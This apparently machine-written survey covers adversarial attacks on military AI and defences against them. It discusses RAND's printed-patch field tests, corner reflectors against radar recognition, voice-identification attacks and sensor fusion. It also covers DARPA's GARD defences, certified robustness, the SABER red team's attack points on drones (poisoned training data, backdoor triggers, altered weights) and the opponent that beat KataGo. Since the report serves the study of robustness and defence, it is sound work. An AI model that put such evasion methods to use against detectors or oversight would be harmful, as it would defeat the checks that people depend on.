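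RAND's 100-foot figure is therefore not a general limit. But Du and colleagues had full knowledge of the detector and pictures of the site taken from the right height. Few crews trying to hide a vehicle would have either.

Their digital tests also failed to predict which patch would work best. Strips laid on the ground around a car lowered the detector's confidence more than a roof patch did in digital images, but less in the physical test. Woo and Lee (2026) stress the same reversal in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. Their digital patches cut mean average precision from 56% to about 6%, but their physical results repeat the figures of Du and colleagues, whom they cite, so the two papers report only one field test between them.

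Researchers have tried to account for field conditions when computing patches. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) describes patches for overhead pictures of ships, with contrast, brightness and noise matched to each scene. But Du and colleagues found that adding simulated rain, snow and fog during computation made their patches weaker.

The most careful recent test supports RAND's findings. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) computed roof decals using only colours their printer could reproduce. They attacked a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. In simulated views from nearly overhead, the decals succeeded 69% of the time at heights of 19–30 metres but only 4% at 50–63 metres. The researchers then photographed printed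 decals on die-cast model vehicles, at distances scaled to match those heights, and none of 21 attempts succeeded.

The decals had no successes in 21 attempts, so the highest success rate p consistent with the data at 95% confidence is 13.3%, found by solving (1 − p)²¹ = 0.05. The test therefore can't rule out the 12.1% rate predicted in simulation. It also used only one detector. Even in simulation, the decals beat a control decal of the same size by less than three percentage points on all four detectors.

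The simulations best show how unpredictable transfer is. One decal succeeded 13 percentage points more often than the control against the segmentation model for which Shrestha and colleagues had computed it. The margin was 60 points against a different model, which they had not used to compute the decal, and under 2 points against a larger version of the original model. An attacker who can't test a patch on the enemy's model has no good way to know which result to expect.

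RAND's finding that printed patches quickly lose effectiveness with distance has held up well. The rate of decline depends on the patch, the camera and how closely the attacker's preparation matched conditions in the field.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even an excellent patch would not hide a moving vehicle from video. If a patch fooled the detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average. At 30 frames per second, that is about once every 3.3 seconds, which they consider enough for clever software to track the vehicle.

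This assumes, as they state in a note, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. Under that assumption, the chance of going 10 seconds without a detection is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the chance of going 30 seconds is 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 8,500.

But consecutive frames have almost the same light, angle and distance, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. Suppose the result stays the same for ten seconds at a time, and the patch works in 99% of ten-second periods. It still fools the detector in 99% of frames, but the average time from one detection period to the next is now 100 × 10 = 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. In that time a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers almost 17 kilometres, compared with 56 metres in 3.3 seconds.

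The physical tests suggest that errors persist. In the car park filmed by Du and colleagues, a blue car in the shade kept only 21% of its original confidence score, while a white car in the sun kept 75%, and neither colour nor shade changes from one frame to the next. In the photographs by Shrestha and colleagues, nearly all of the small average drop in confidence came from one of seven poses. A drone that keeps moving would change the angle and break up some of the gaps, and no patch in these field tests came close to 99%. Still, if errors persist at all, the average gap from a patch that reached 99% would be at least 3.3 seconds and could be far longer.

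### Radar images and intercepted speech

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes that a moving sensor collects along its path. It works at night and through vegetation, but people need special training to read the images, so it is tempting to automate that work. Painted patterns are no use against this radar, but Red can use corner reflectors, cheap three-sided metal shapes that send a radar beam back towards its source and show up as bright spots.

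Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors one foot wide on radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Their detector had a mean average precision of 57%. This fell to 32% with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, but stayed at 57% when the reflectors were placed randomly in the scene. After the researchers retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56%. They add that a bright spot attracts attention and might lead Blue to send a camera for a closer look.

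They conclude that target-recognition models do not appear to add any weakness that an enemy would exploit in practice, which goes further than the evidence. A fall from 57% to 32% is a serious weakness until somebody notices it and retrains the model. The model also recovered against a disguise that the defender already knew, with the reflector in the same position each time. A cleverer attacker would vary the arrangement. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes a search for arrangements that fool radar recognition from any direction, usually with four reflectors, the fewest that cover the full circle, each 0.3 metres across. It includes tests on models that the attacker has not seen, but like RAND's work it relies on simulation.

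For intercepted communications, Zhang and colleagues used a model that identifies speakers by their voices. It was right 82% of the time on Mandarin recordings of 100 people. Accuracy fell to 70% under an attack computed from a model's gradients, 75% when the volume was turned down, 56% when static was added, and 32% when the sampling rate was reduced. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which listeners could not hear, significantly lowered accuracy.

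The crude methods clearly did better here, but the comparison was uneven because the computed attack was designed to make software transcribe the wrong words, not to disguise a voice. It did so in every one of RAND's digital tests, including one in which "we plan on retreating" became "continue forward". But it required full knowledge of the transcription model and stopped working when the researchers sent the recording by radio. They noted that newer audio attacks worked over the air in quiet laboratories without access to the model's internals, and warned that such attacks might be approaching practical use.

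The result supports RAND's view that an enemy may not need adversarial attacks, because a very simple change lowered the model's accuracy by 50 percentage points.

### Combining sensors

Zhang and colleagues recommend sensor fusion, which means combining evidence from several sensors before deciding what is there, because a deception that works on one kind of sensor may not work on another. A patch on a roof, for example, has no effect on radar. The benefit depends on the rule used to combine the evidence.

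Suppose Blue has three sensors that each detect the asset 80% of the time, independently, and Blue acts when at least two agree. Blue then finds the asset 90% of the time. If a patch blinds the camera, the other two sensors must both detect the asset, and the figure falls to 64%. Acting on any single detection would raise it to 96%. But if each sensor also gives a false alarm at 1% of empty sites, this rule would produce false alarms at about 3% of them, compared with 0.03% under the majority rule. These figures are invented, but any army that combines sensors faces the same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms.

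Sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian walking with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Two of the three failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of the pedestrian's movement, so it could not predict that their paths would cross. The researchers recommend keeping a continuous record of each object, whatever its current label.

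Later maritime work supports sensor fusion as a defence against an attack on a single sensor. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025) describes an experiment in which patches attacked only the optical model of a vessel's detection system. The fused system's confidence stayed essentially unchanged, and the system did better than an optical model retrained on 197 such patches.

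Fusion works less well if the sensors detect an object but the camera misidentifies it. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied ports threatened by uncrewed boats carrying explosives. In digital tests, patches on the hull hid a boat from the camera in at most 29% of attempts, and none of 420 configurations made a hostile boat look harmless. A boat that the camera misses still appears on radar, so simply comparing the two sensors' detections would raise an alarm. But a boat disguised as an ordinary fishing boat, as in some Houthi attacks in the Red Sea, passes this check because both sensors detect it.

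Reifschneider's remedy is to check whether the boat moves like the kind of vessel it appears to be. A limit on how fast boats approached the port flagged 94–95% of supposed recreational boats heading straight for it at 15–20 knots, while a limit on speed alone flagged 12%. Using both limits caught more indirect approaches but also falsely flagged 12.3% of real recreational traffic. An attacker who turned towards the port late could cut the warning to about a minute. The tests used recorded ship-tracking reports and simulated attacks, not real radar data.

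Reifschneider thus provides better evidence than the Jeep test for RAND's claim that ordinary disguise can beat computed patterns. Hartnett and colleagues did not compare their patches with camouflage nets or any other traditional way of hiding a vehicle.

### Speed of response

Zhang and colleagues compare attacks on AI with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar. The advantage went to the side that was quicker to recognise that the enemy had beaten a device, withdraw it and issue a replacement. For AI, they estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, sending out new software takes hours, and training people takes weeks. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice an attack, which they say depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts.

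This is the weak point in their argument that an attack works only once after Blue discovers it. Radar operators can often see jamming on their screens, but a detector gives no sign of what it has missed, as with the striped trucks in Ukraine. The comparison with electronic warfare is good, but it favours the defender only if people regularly check some of what the models reject.

### What the study left out

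RAND's evidence comes from a few models and very simple data. For the field test, the researchers used one detector design and one method of computing patches, and they trained each detector for no more than eight hours on a single graphics processor. Hartnett and colleagues write that their results could change with better models or other attacks, although they doubt that more resources would produce a patch that works in a wide range of conditions. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Department of Defense reproduce published attacks on its own systems, which is close to the purpose of the later SABER field exercises.

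The RAND researchers also left out attacks through computer networks, so their reassuring conclusion doesn't cover them. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, cite RAND to support the view that academic attacks may fail in real situations. But they add that an attacker who already has access to the network can often attack the AI part of a system more easily by ordinary hacking. Such an attacker may prefer to degrade a model's output quietly, even when able to do something more destructive.

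The researchers studied only hiding, not decoys, although in RAND's scenario Red can also flood Blue with false alarms until Blue's analysts fall behind or start to ignore the models. They point out that decoys would give Blue examples to train on, an advantage Blue would not have against attacks that nobody notices. Yet their digital patches produced false detections more reliably than any other effect. The printed patterns did not produce them from the air, but a decoy does not have to be a computed pattern or fit on the roof of a moving vehicle.

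## DARPA's programmes to defend and attack military AI

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. From 2019 until about 2024, it paid researchers to build defences for AI models under a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). In March 2025 it announced another programme, SABER, which pays companies to attack the AI in military ground vehicles and drones. DARPA did not know how well the attacks in the research literature would work on a battlefield.

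### What GARD produced

When DARPA (2019) launched GARD, it gave the example of a stop sign visually altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit, though any driver would still have recognised it. DARPA criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific, predefined attacks. DARPA's *GARD*, a summary of the programme, describes a plan for researchers to work out why models are vulnerable and build defences against broad categories of attack. They would test these defences in scenarios, since the usual measures of robustness often had little to do with security.

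GARD's most visible product is free software. Its Armory testbed runs a defence against known attacks and lets researchers vary the scenario to see whether the result holds (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that began outside GARD but was developed further with the programme's help. The APRICOT dataset lets researchers check how well printed patches work against detectors in real surroundings. Google Research contributed a set of "test dummies", each representing a common idea for a defence. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, defended this openness to MeriTalk by comparing the field with cryptography, where letting outsiders attack a design has helped to improve it.

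DARPA also gave some of the tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon created in 2022 to speed up its adoption of AI. Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office behind GARD, announced this in March 2024 and said the tools could be customised for military needs. GARD was ending by then. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025.

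Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both added noise and physical patches, but the remarks DefenseScoop reported include no figures. The defences could be better than the alternatives and still fail often.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes the set-up of GARD's seventh evaluation. The test used street scenes from a driving simulator, with green rectangles marking where the attacker could put a patch. GARD pasted the patches onto the finished images instead of having the simulator draw them as part of the scene. In RAND's tests, pasted patches worked far better than printed ones, so GARD's attackers probably had an easier job than attackers in the field would have. Erring towards a strong attacker is a reasonable, cautious way to test a defence, but it doesn't help anyone judge how often an army would need that defence.

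### Training a model on attacks against itself

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on images as they come. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within a fixed budget. Let w stand for the model's weights, e for the limit on the change d, and E for the average over the training images. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a problem with two parts:

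min over w of E[ max over |d| ≤ e of L(x + d, y, w) ]

The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing the change that raises the loss most, and the developer solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep that maximum loss low.

In practice the training program alternates between the two. It takes a handful of images, holds the weights fixed, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats this perhaps ten times, pulling back any pixel that has moved further than e. Next it holds the altered images and their correct labels fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. It then computes new attacks against the updated weights for the next handful. With ten attack steps, each round takes eleven gradient computations instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

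Ten steps of search find a bad input, though not necessarily the worst one. The trained model resists attacks about as strong as the ones it trained on, but a better search might find inputs that still fool it.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Madry and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs that RAND also used. It labelled 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after normal training but only 87.3% after adversarial training. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to eight steps out of 255, the adversarially trained network still labelled about 46% correctly, while the normally trained one got almost everything wrong. This fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues, since adversarial training discourages a model from using faint patterns that help to predict the label.

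Six years later, much larger networks and many computer-generated training images had raised accuracy under attack to 74%, with about 94% on unaltered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported this result in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They also estimated how robustness grows with more data and computing power, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. They found that people reach about the same limit, because some permitted attacks change a tiny picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

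These scores are for small changes spread over a whole image, not for patches, and an army may have few pictures to train on. *ARMOR* (2026) presents a training method for aerial detectors in that situation and tests it with printed patches on car roofs. The table gives the detector's average confidence that a car is present.

| Video | Patch on roof | Ordinary detector | Detector with ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
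| Side street | No | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Side street | Yes | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| With motion blur | No | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| With motion blur | Yes | 0.11 | 0.59 |

With a detection threshold of 0.5, the patch hides the average car from the ordinary detector but not from the defended one. On the side street, the defence slightly raised the detector's confidence in cars without patches. Under motion blur, the defence lowered that confidence sharply, to 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so the detector would probably miss a fair number of these cars. The motion blur result is more worrying because a drone's camera moves nearly all the time.

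The defence also worked against patches laid on the ground around a car, where average confidence was 0.78, compared with 0.21–0.66 for rival defences. But the patches in these physical tests were transferred, meaning the attacker had not computed them against ARMOR.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Many early defences failed once they faced attacks designed to defeat them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on making the model's gradient useless to an attacker, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

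For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before the model processes the image. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, attacks that follow the gradient fail, and the developers report high robustness. But somewhat larger changes, still within the budget, do alter the rounded values, and some combination of them still fools the model. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, then try the resulting image on the complete system. Other defences made random changes to each image, and attackers defeated these by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

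Adversarial training does not hide the gradient, and the robustness that Madry and colleagues had measured held up in the same study. This is largely why the method has remained popular.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a longer series of attacks and defences. Adversarial training first stopped single-step attacks, so attackers began to use many steps. Developers responded with defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's outputs, and attackers beat that too. An attacker needs only one route that the defender has failed to close. Researchers have since beaten defended Go programs and language models in much the same way.

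Some defences against patches have trouble even when nobody is trying to get around them. These programs look for a patch in the picture and remove it or warn about it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), researchers printed 30 kinds of patch and photographed them from three, six and nine metres. Two defences effectively removed the printed patches, and the researchers concluded that defences which work on digital patches generally work on printed ones. Another defence, PAD, tended to mistake people for patches, a serious fault in a system meant to detect people. All the defences did worst when the camera faced the patch almost directly.

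*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports tests of two such defences, including PAD, on unfamiliar high-resolution images. Both had done well on the dataset they were trained on. On the new images, PAD often missed the patch or covered only a small part of it, and it sometimes blacked out buildings instead. The other defence's score for locating patches fell by about half. Printing a patch on paper thus seems to weaken these defences less than placing it in new surroundings does, and they are brittle in the same way as the models they protect.

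### Guarantees from noisy copies

Certified robustness offers a way out of the cycle, because a certificate covers every attack below a stated size, including attacks nobody has thought of. The proof is easy for a plain weighted sum. In the earlier example of a 10,000-pixel image, the weights had an average size of 0.01, so changing each pixel by at most e moves the score by at most 0.01 × 10,000 × e = 100e. The tank image scored +1, so no attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.01 can hide the tank.

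Interval bound propagation extends this idea to a neural network. It computes the lowest and highest values that each unit in a layer could take under attack, then uses those limits to compute the limits for the next layer. According to Cullen and colleagues, it takes too much time and memory to be practical for complex networks and large images.

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier, because it treats the network as a sealed box. The program makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to each. The noise on every colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The network labels all the copies, and the label with the most votes becomes the output. From the votes, the program works out pA, a lower bound on the chance that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB, an upper bound on the chance of the runner-up. The vote is then certain to come out the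 same for any change to the image smaller than

R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability p into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

The formula follows from how much two clouds of noise overlap. If an attacker changes the image by d, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by |d|/s standard deviations. After a small shift, most of the new cloud still lies where the old one did, so the vote can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that in the worst case pA falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |d|/s) and pB rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + |d|/s), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. The winning label keeps its lead until the two probabilities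 are equal, which happens when |d| = R.

If s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, with colour values running from 0 to 1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A change of 0.32 could lower the winning label's share from 90% to 74%, and a change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, level with the runner-up.

A radius of 0.64 is small for a real photograph. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. If the attacker changes every value equally, the certificate covers a change of 0.64/388 = 0.00165 per value, or 0.42 of one step on the 255-step scale of an image file. A visible patch that covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each of their 7,500 values by 0.5 makes a change of about 43 by the same measure, nearly 70 times the certified radius.

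More noise would increase R if the votes stayed the same, but it also makes the object harder for the network to recognise, which changes the votes. With s = 0.5, the typical noise on each value is half the distance from black to white. The number of copies also limits R. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, pA is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.9. Spread over the image, that is only about one and a quarter steps per value. A computer that labels 1,000 images a second would need 100 seconds to certify this picture. The work is easy to divide among many processors, as Cullen and colleagues note, but a small drone has few.

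Researchers have also devised certificates for patches. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, had a network classify an image many times, each time from a narrow band with the rest hidden, and counted each result as a vote. A patch can affect only the votes from bands that it touches. Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide and the network votes on 224 bands, each 20 pixels wide and starting one pixel after the last. A patch 40 pixels wide touches at most 59 bands. The attacker can switch at most 59 votes from the leading label to the runner-up, so no pattern on a patch of that width can overturn a lead of more than 118 votes. A guarantee against patches suits the battlefield threat much better than one that assumes a limit on the change to each pixel. However, a network that has to recognise a vehicle from a narrow strip will often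 misclassify it.

### Whether a certificate amounts to security

Cullen and colleagues, whose work Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group supported, argue that certificates do not yet provide security and may even harm it, mainly because a certificate shows that a model's output is stable but not that it is correct. Suppose an attacker has already altered a picture of a tank so that the model labels it a school bus. If the model also labels most of the noisy copies "school bus", the program will issue a certificate for that label. In an extreme case, a classifier that gives every image the same label with a probability of 0.75 can certify everything, even though it is useless.

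A certificate can also help an attacker, because it marks out a region where searching for adversarial examples is pointless. Cullen and colleagues therefore want developers to show certificates only to people they trust with the model. They add that the usual certificates don't cover rotating or shifting an image, and that the guarantee shrinks when an attacker measures changes differently, as in the division by 388 above. They worry most about how people will understand the word "guarantee", because users who believe a model is certified against deception may neglect other precautions, and the result would be "security theater".

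The authors accept the objection that any improvement in robustness makes a model more secure, but think that false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. Mangal, Leino and colleagues had already made a stronger case for certificates in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). They treat resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement, since a model without it should not be used where security is critical. They also value certificates for ending the cycle of attack and defence, at least for changes within the certified size.

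The best reply to Cullen and colleagues is to use certificates when testing a model instead of when operating it. Testers have labelled pictures, which answers the main objection that nobody knows the right label in the field. If a model correctly labels 800 of 1,000 test pictures and can certify 600 of those, no attack below the certified size would have changed its answer on any of the 600. An ordinary test against known attacks can't establish this. The guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of picture or larger changes, and an operator who receives a certificate with a live image should not take it as a sign that the image is genuine.

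For armed forces, the small size of the changes the guarantee covers matters more than the philosophical point. Even a perfect certificate against changes of half a grey level would not protect against paint, tyres or patches. It would be more useful against an opponent who can alter image files directly through the data link, although that opponent has no reason to keep the changes small unless a person is also watching.

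### SABER's premise and its red team

GARD and the research around it started from attacks that work in laboratories, whereas SABER starts from doubt about whether those attacks work in the field. DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), states that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks to systems on the battlefield remain largely unknown. It treats laboratory results as an upper limit on what attackers can achieve. Researchers usually give the attacker full knowledge of the model and exact control of its input. A real attacker has to obtain that knowledge and then deal with weather, glare and a moving camera.

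The premise is broadly right, though it depends on what "demonstrated" means. RAND and others had already tested printed patches outdoors, but on detectors they had trained themselves. Russian units have certainly used disguises in operations, but nobody has published a measurement of the effect. A controlled test of attacks on a complete military system would be new, at least in public.

Nathaniel Bastian, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, manages the programme. He told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that work on the subject had "overly focused on the model" and neglected everything around it. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) showed bidders a diagram of a drone's AI with eight points of attack. An opponent could arrange the scene so that the drone's own cameras collect poisoned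 training data, or break into the database and poison it there. The opponent could also interfere with a sensor, corrupt its data link, alter the model's weights, or degrade the data that reaches the model in flight. Other options are to query the model to learn how it works, or to place a patch or a backdoor trigger where the drone will see it.

SABER's red team, which plays the enemy, consists of contractors who develop the attacks and government specialists who plan and carry them out during the exercises. One contractor builds a toolkit that combines all the attacks. Other groups supply the vehicles and drones and act as the defending side.

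The red team may use printed objects, hacking and electronic warfare, but only to affect the AI. For example, it may hack into a vehicle and change the model's weights so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but it may not hack the steering itself. The rule keeps the exercise focused on the question DARPA wants to answer, although it excludes attacks a real enemy might prefer.

The call for bids does not guarantee the attackers passwords, model weights or backdoors in advance, but DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a plan to compare several levels of access, from white-box to what DARPA calls hidden-box. If DARPA makes this comparison, the results could show how much secrecy protects a complete system. RAND's experiment on tiny photographs suggested that secrecy protects a model very little,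 but could not test whether this holds for real equipment.

### Exercises on vehicles and drones

Each of SABER's two exercises lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week. The first exercise uses self-driving ground vehicles that cross rough terrain to a destination, and the red team tries to lower their average speed. These vehicles will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, so fooling one camera may achieve little. One bidder assumed that the vehicles would come from RACER, a DARPA programme for fast off-road driving, but DARPA neither confirmed nor denied this. DARPA has since finished RACER with an eighth experiment, at Fort Irwin in California.

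The second exercise uses small helicopter-style drones on missions such as reconnaissance and strike. The red team tries to reduce the share of missions that succeed. The drones' only sensors will probably be cameras, ordinary and perhaps thermal, which should make them easier to deceive. But they can approach from any direction, whereas a ground vehicle tends to follow predictable paths where an attacker can place something to deceive it.

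DARPA scores the red team with one formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a vehicle slowed to 40% of its usual speed gives P = 0.4. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c add to 1, and DARPA can change them between exercises. In the first experiment, the red team uses existing tools to set a baseline. DARPA then expects effectiveness to rise 10%, 20% and finally 40% above that baseline.

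This score can rise without the attacks doing more damage. Suppose the weights are equal and the baseline attack leaves a vehicle with 80% of its speed, with time and cost both at 0.5. The denominator is then 0.6 and effectiveness is 1.67. To raise effectiveness by 40%, the red team has to reduce the denominator to 0.43. It could slow the vehicle to 29% of its usual speed at the same time and cost, or leave the vehicle at 80% and cut both time and cost by about half. Either change would matter to an army, because an enemy is more likely to use a cheap and quick attack. But a commander would want to know which change had happened, and the score alone can't show that.

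The comparison with the baseline also won't show whether the new tools caused any improvement. Bastian hypothesises that a red team with these tools can assess a system better than a team without them. But by the ninth month the red team will also have spent months getting to know the vehicle. To separate the effect of the tools from that of experience, DARPA would need a second team that spent as long with the vehicle but used only the old tools, and its published plans don't mention one.

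SABER also leaves out language models and other generative AI. DARPA chose classifiers, detectors and similar models because it expected them to become common in military systems soon.

### Contracts, secrecy and the missing results

DARPA awarded the first known contracts in February 2026. They are worth $3.9 million for BAE Systems and $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total $12.6 million.

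The main job of contractors on DARPA's SABER programme is to attack military AI. When a bidder asked whether SABER also covered defence, DARPA replied that the programme "is not interested in defense". The red team will share its findings with the defending side, but others are responsible for making the systems more robust.

Neither DARPA nor its contractors appear to have published any results from SABER. It may be too early for most of them, as the programme allows four months for preparation, then nine for the ground vehicles and nine for the drones. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates BAE's award to 1 February 2026. If the programme started then, the ground exercise began around June 2026 and will end around February 2027, with its four experiments around June, August and November 2026 and February 2027. The drone exercise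 will follow from around March to November 2027. DARPA has not confirmed this schedule.

The public may never learn much about these experiments. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance or higher, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. The secrecy has an obvious reason, since a list of attacks that stop American vehicles would help an enemy as much as the engineers fixing those vehicles. But DARPA loses the benefit that Draper saw in openness. Outside researchers can download GARD's tools and show that a defence fails, as Athalye and colleagues did with earlier defences, but they will not be able to check a claim that a vehicle withstood SABER's red team.

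The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme on robustness against attack, along with research on interpreting and controlling AI. DARPA (2026) responded in June with a list of research challenges, based partly on a January workshop with eight leading American AI companies. The challenges still include finding defences against broad categories of attack, which GARD had set out to do in 2019.

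## How the Go program KataGo was beaten

AI systems can remain brittle even when they are far stronger than any human. The detectors in these tests cannot show this, because they make many mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive them. The board game Go offers a better test, because its best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in over 97% of games. The opponent plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

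In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo plays extremely well. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026).

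### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores what might happen next, adding one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. Each addition is called a visit. At every branch, the search follows the move with the highest value of

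V + a × P × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

V is the average estimate of how well the move turns out, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and a is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rated as probable but that the search has rarely tried. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

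The network learned from tens of millions of games that KataGo played against itself. Training adjusted it to predict both the moves the search preferred and the winner. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional. With 512 search visits per move, they estimate that KataGo is more than 600 rating points above the best human, enough to win about 97% of games.

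One might expect self-play to make a program robust, since the program always faces an opponent that searches for its mistakes. In theory, idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that makes a particular opponent play badly. To find one, Wang and colleagues started with a network with random weights and had it play about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo. The new network learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but they did not use its weights.

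The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker won often enough, they switched to a stronger version or allowed KataGo more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The researchers' first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When the researchers prohibited KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost every game. But repeating the training against the patched program produced a much more effective attacker. The patch also created a new weakness, because in some positions passing is the only safe move.

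The second attacker places a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human player would easily see that KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but KataGo misses this. It usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. As with the Air Force's target-recognition program, its confidence does not show that it is failing.

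More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

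KataGo can't search every sequence of moves, because if each turn offers 200 moves, there are more than 10¹⁸ ways to play the next eight. It uses its network to choose which sequences to explore and to evaluate the positions they reach. If the network misjudges rings, most of the search will repeat the error. The attacker also adapted to deeper search. In a sample of games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture, compared with 8.4 moves against ten million visits.

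The attacker plays Go poorly. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's rank. It was at a disadvantage against these human opponents because it was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs.

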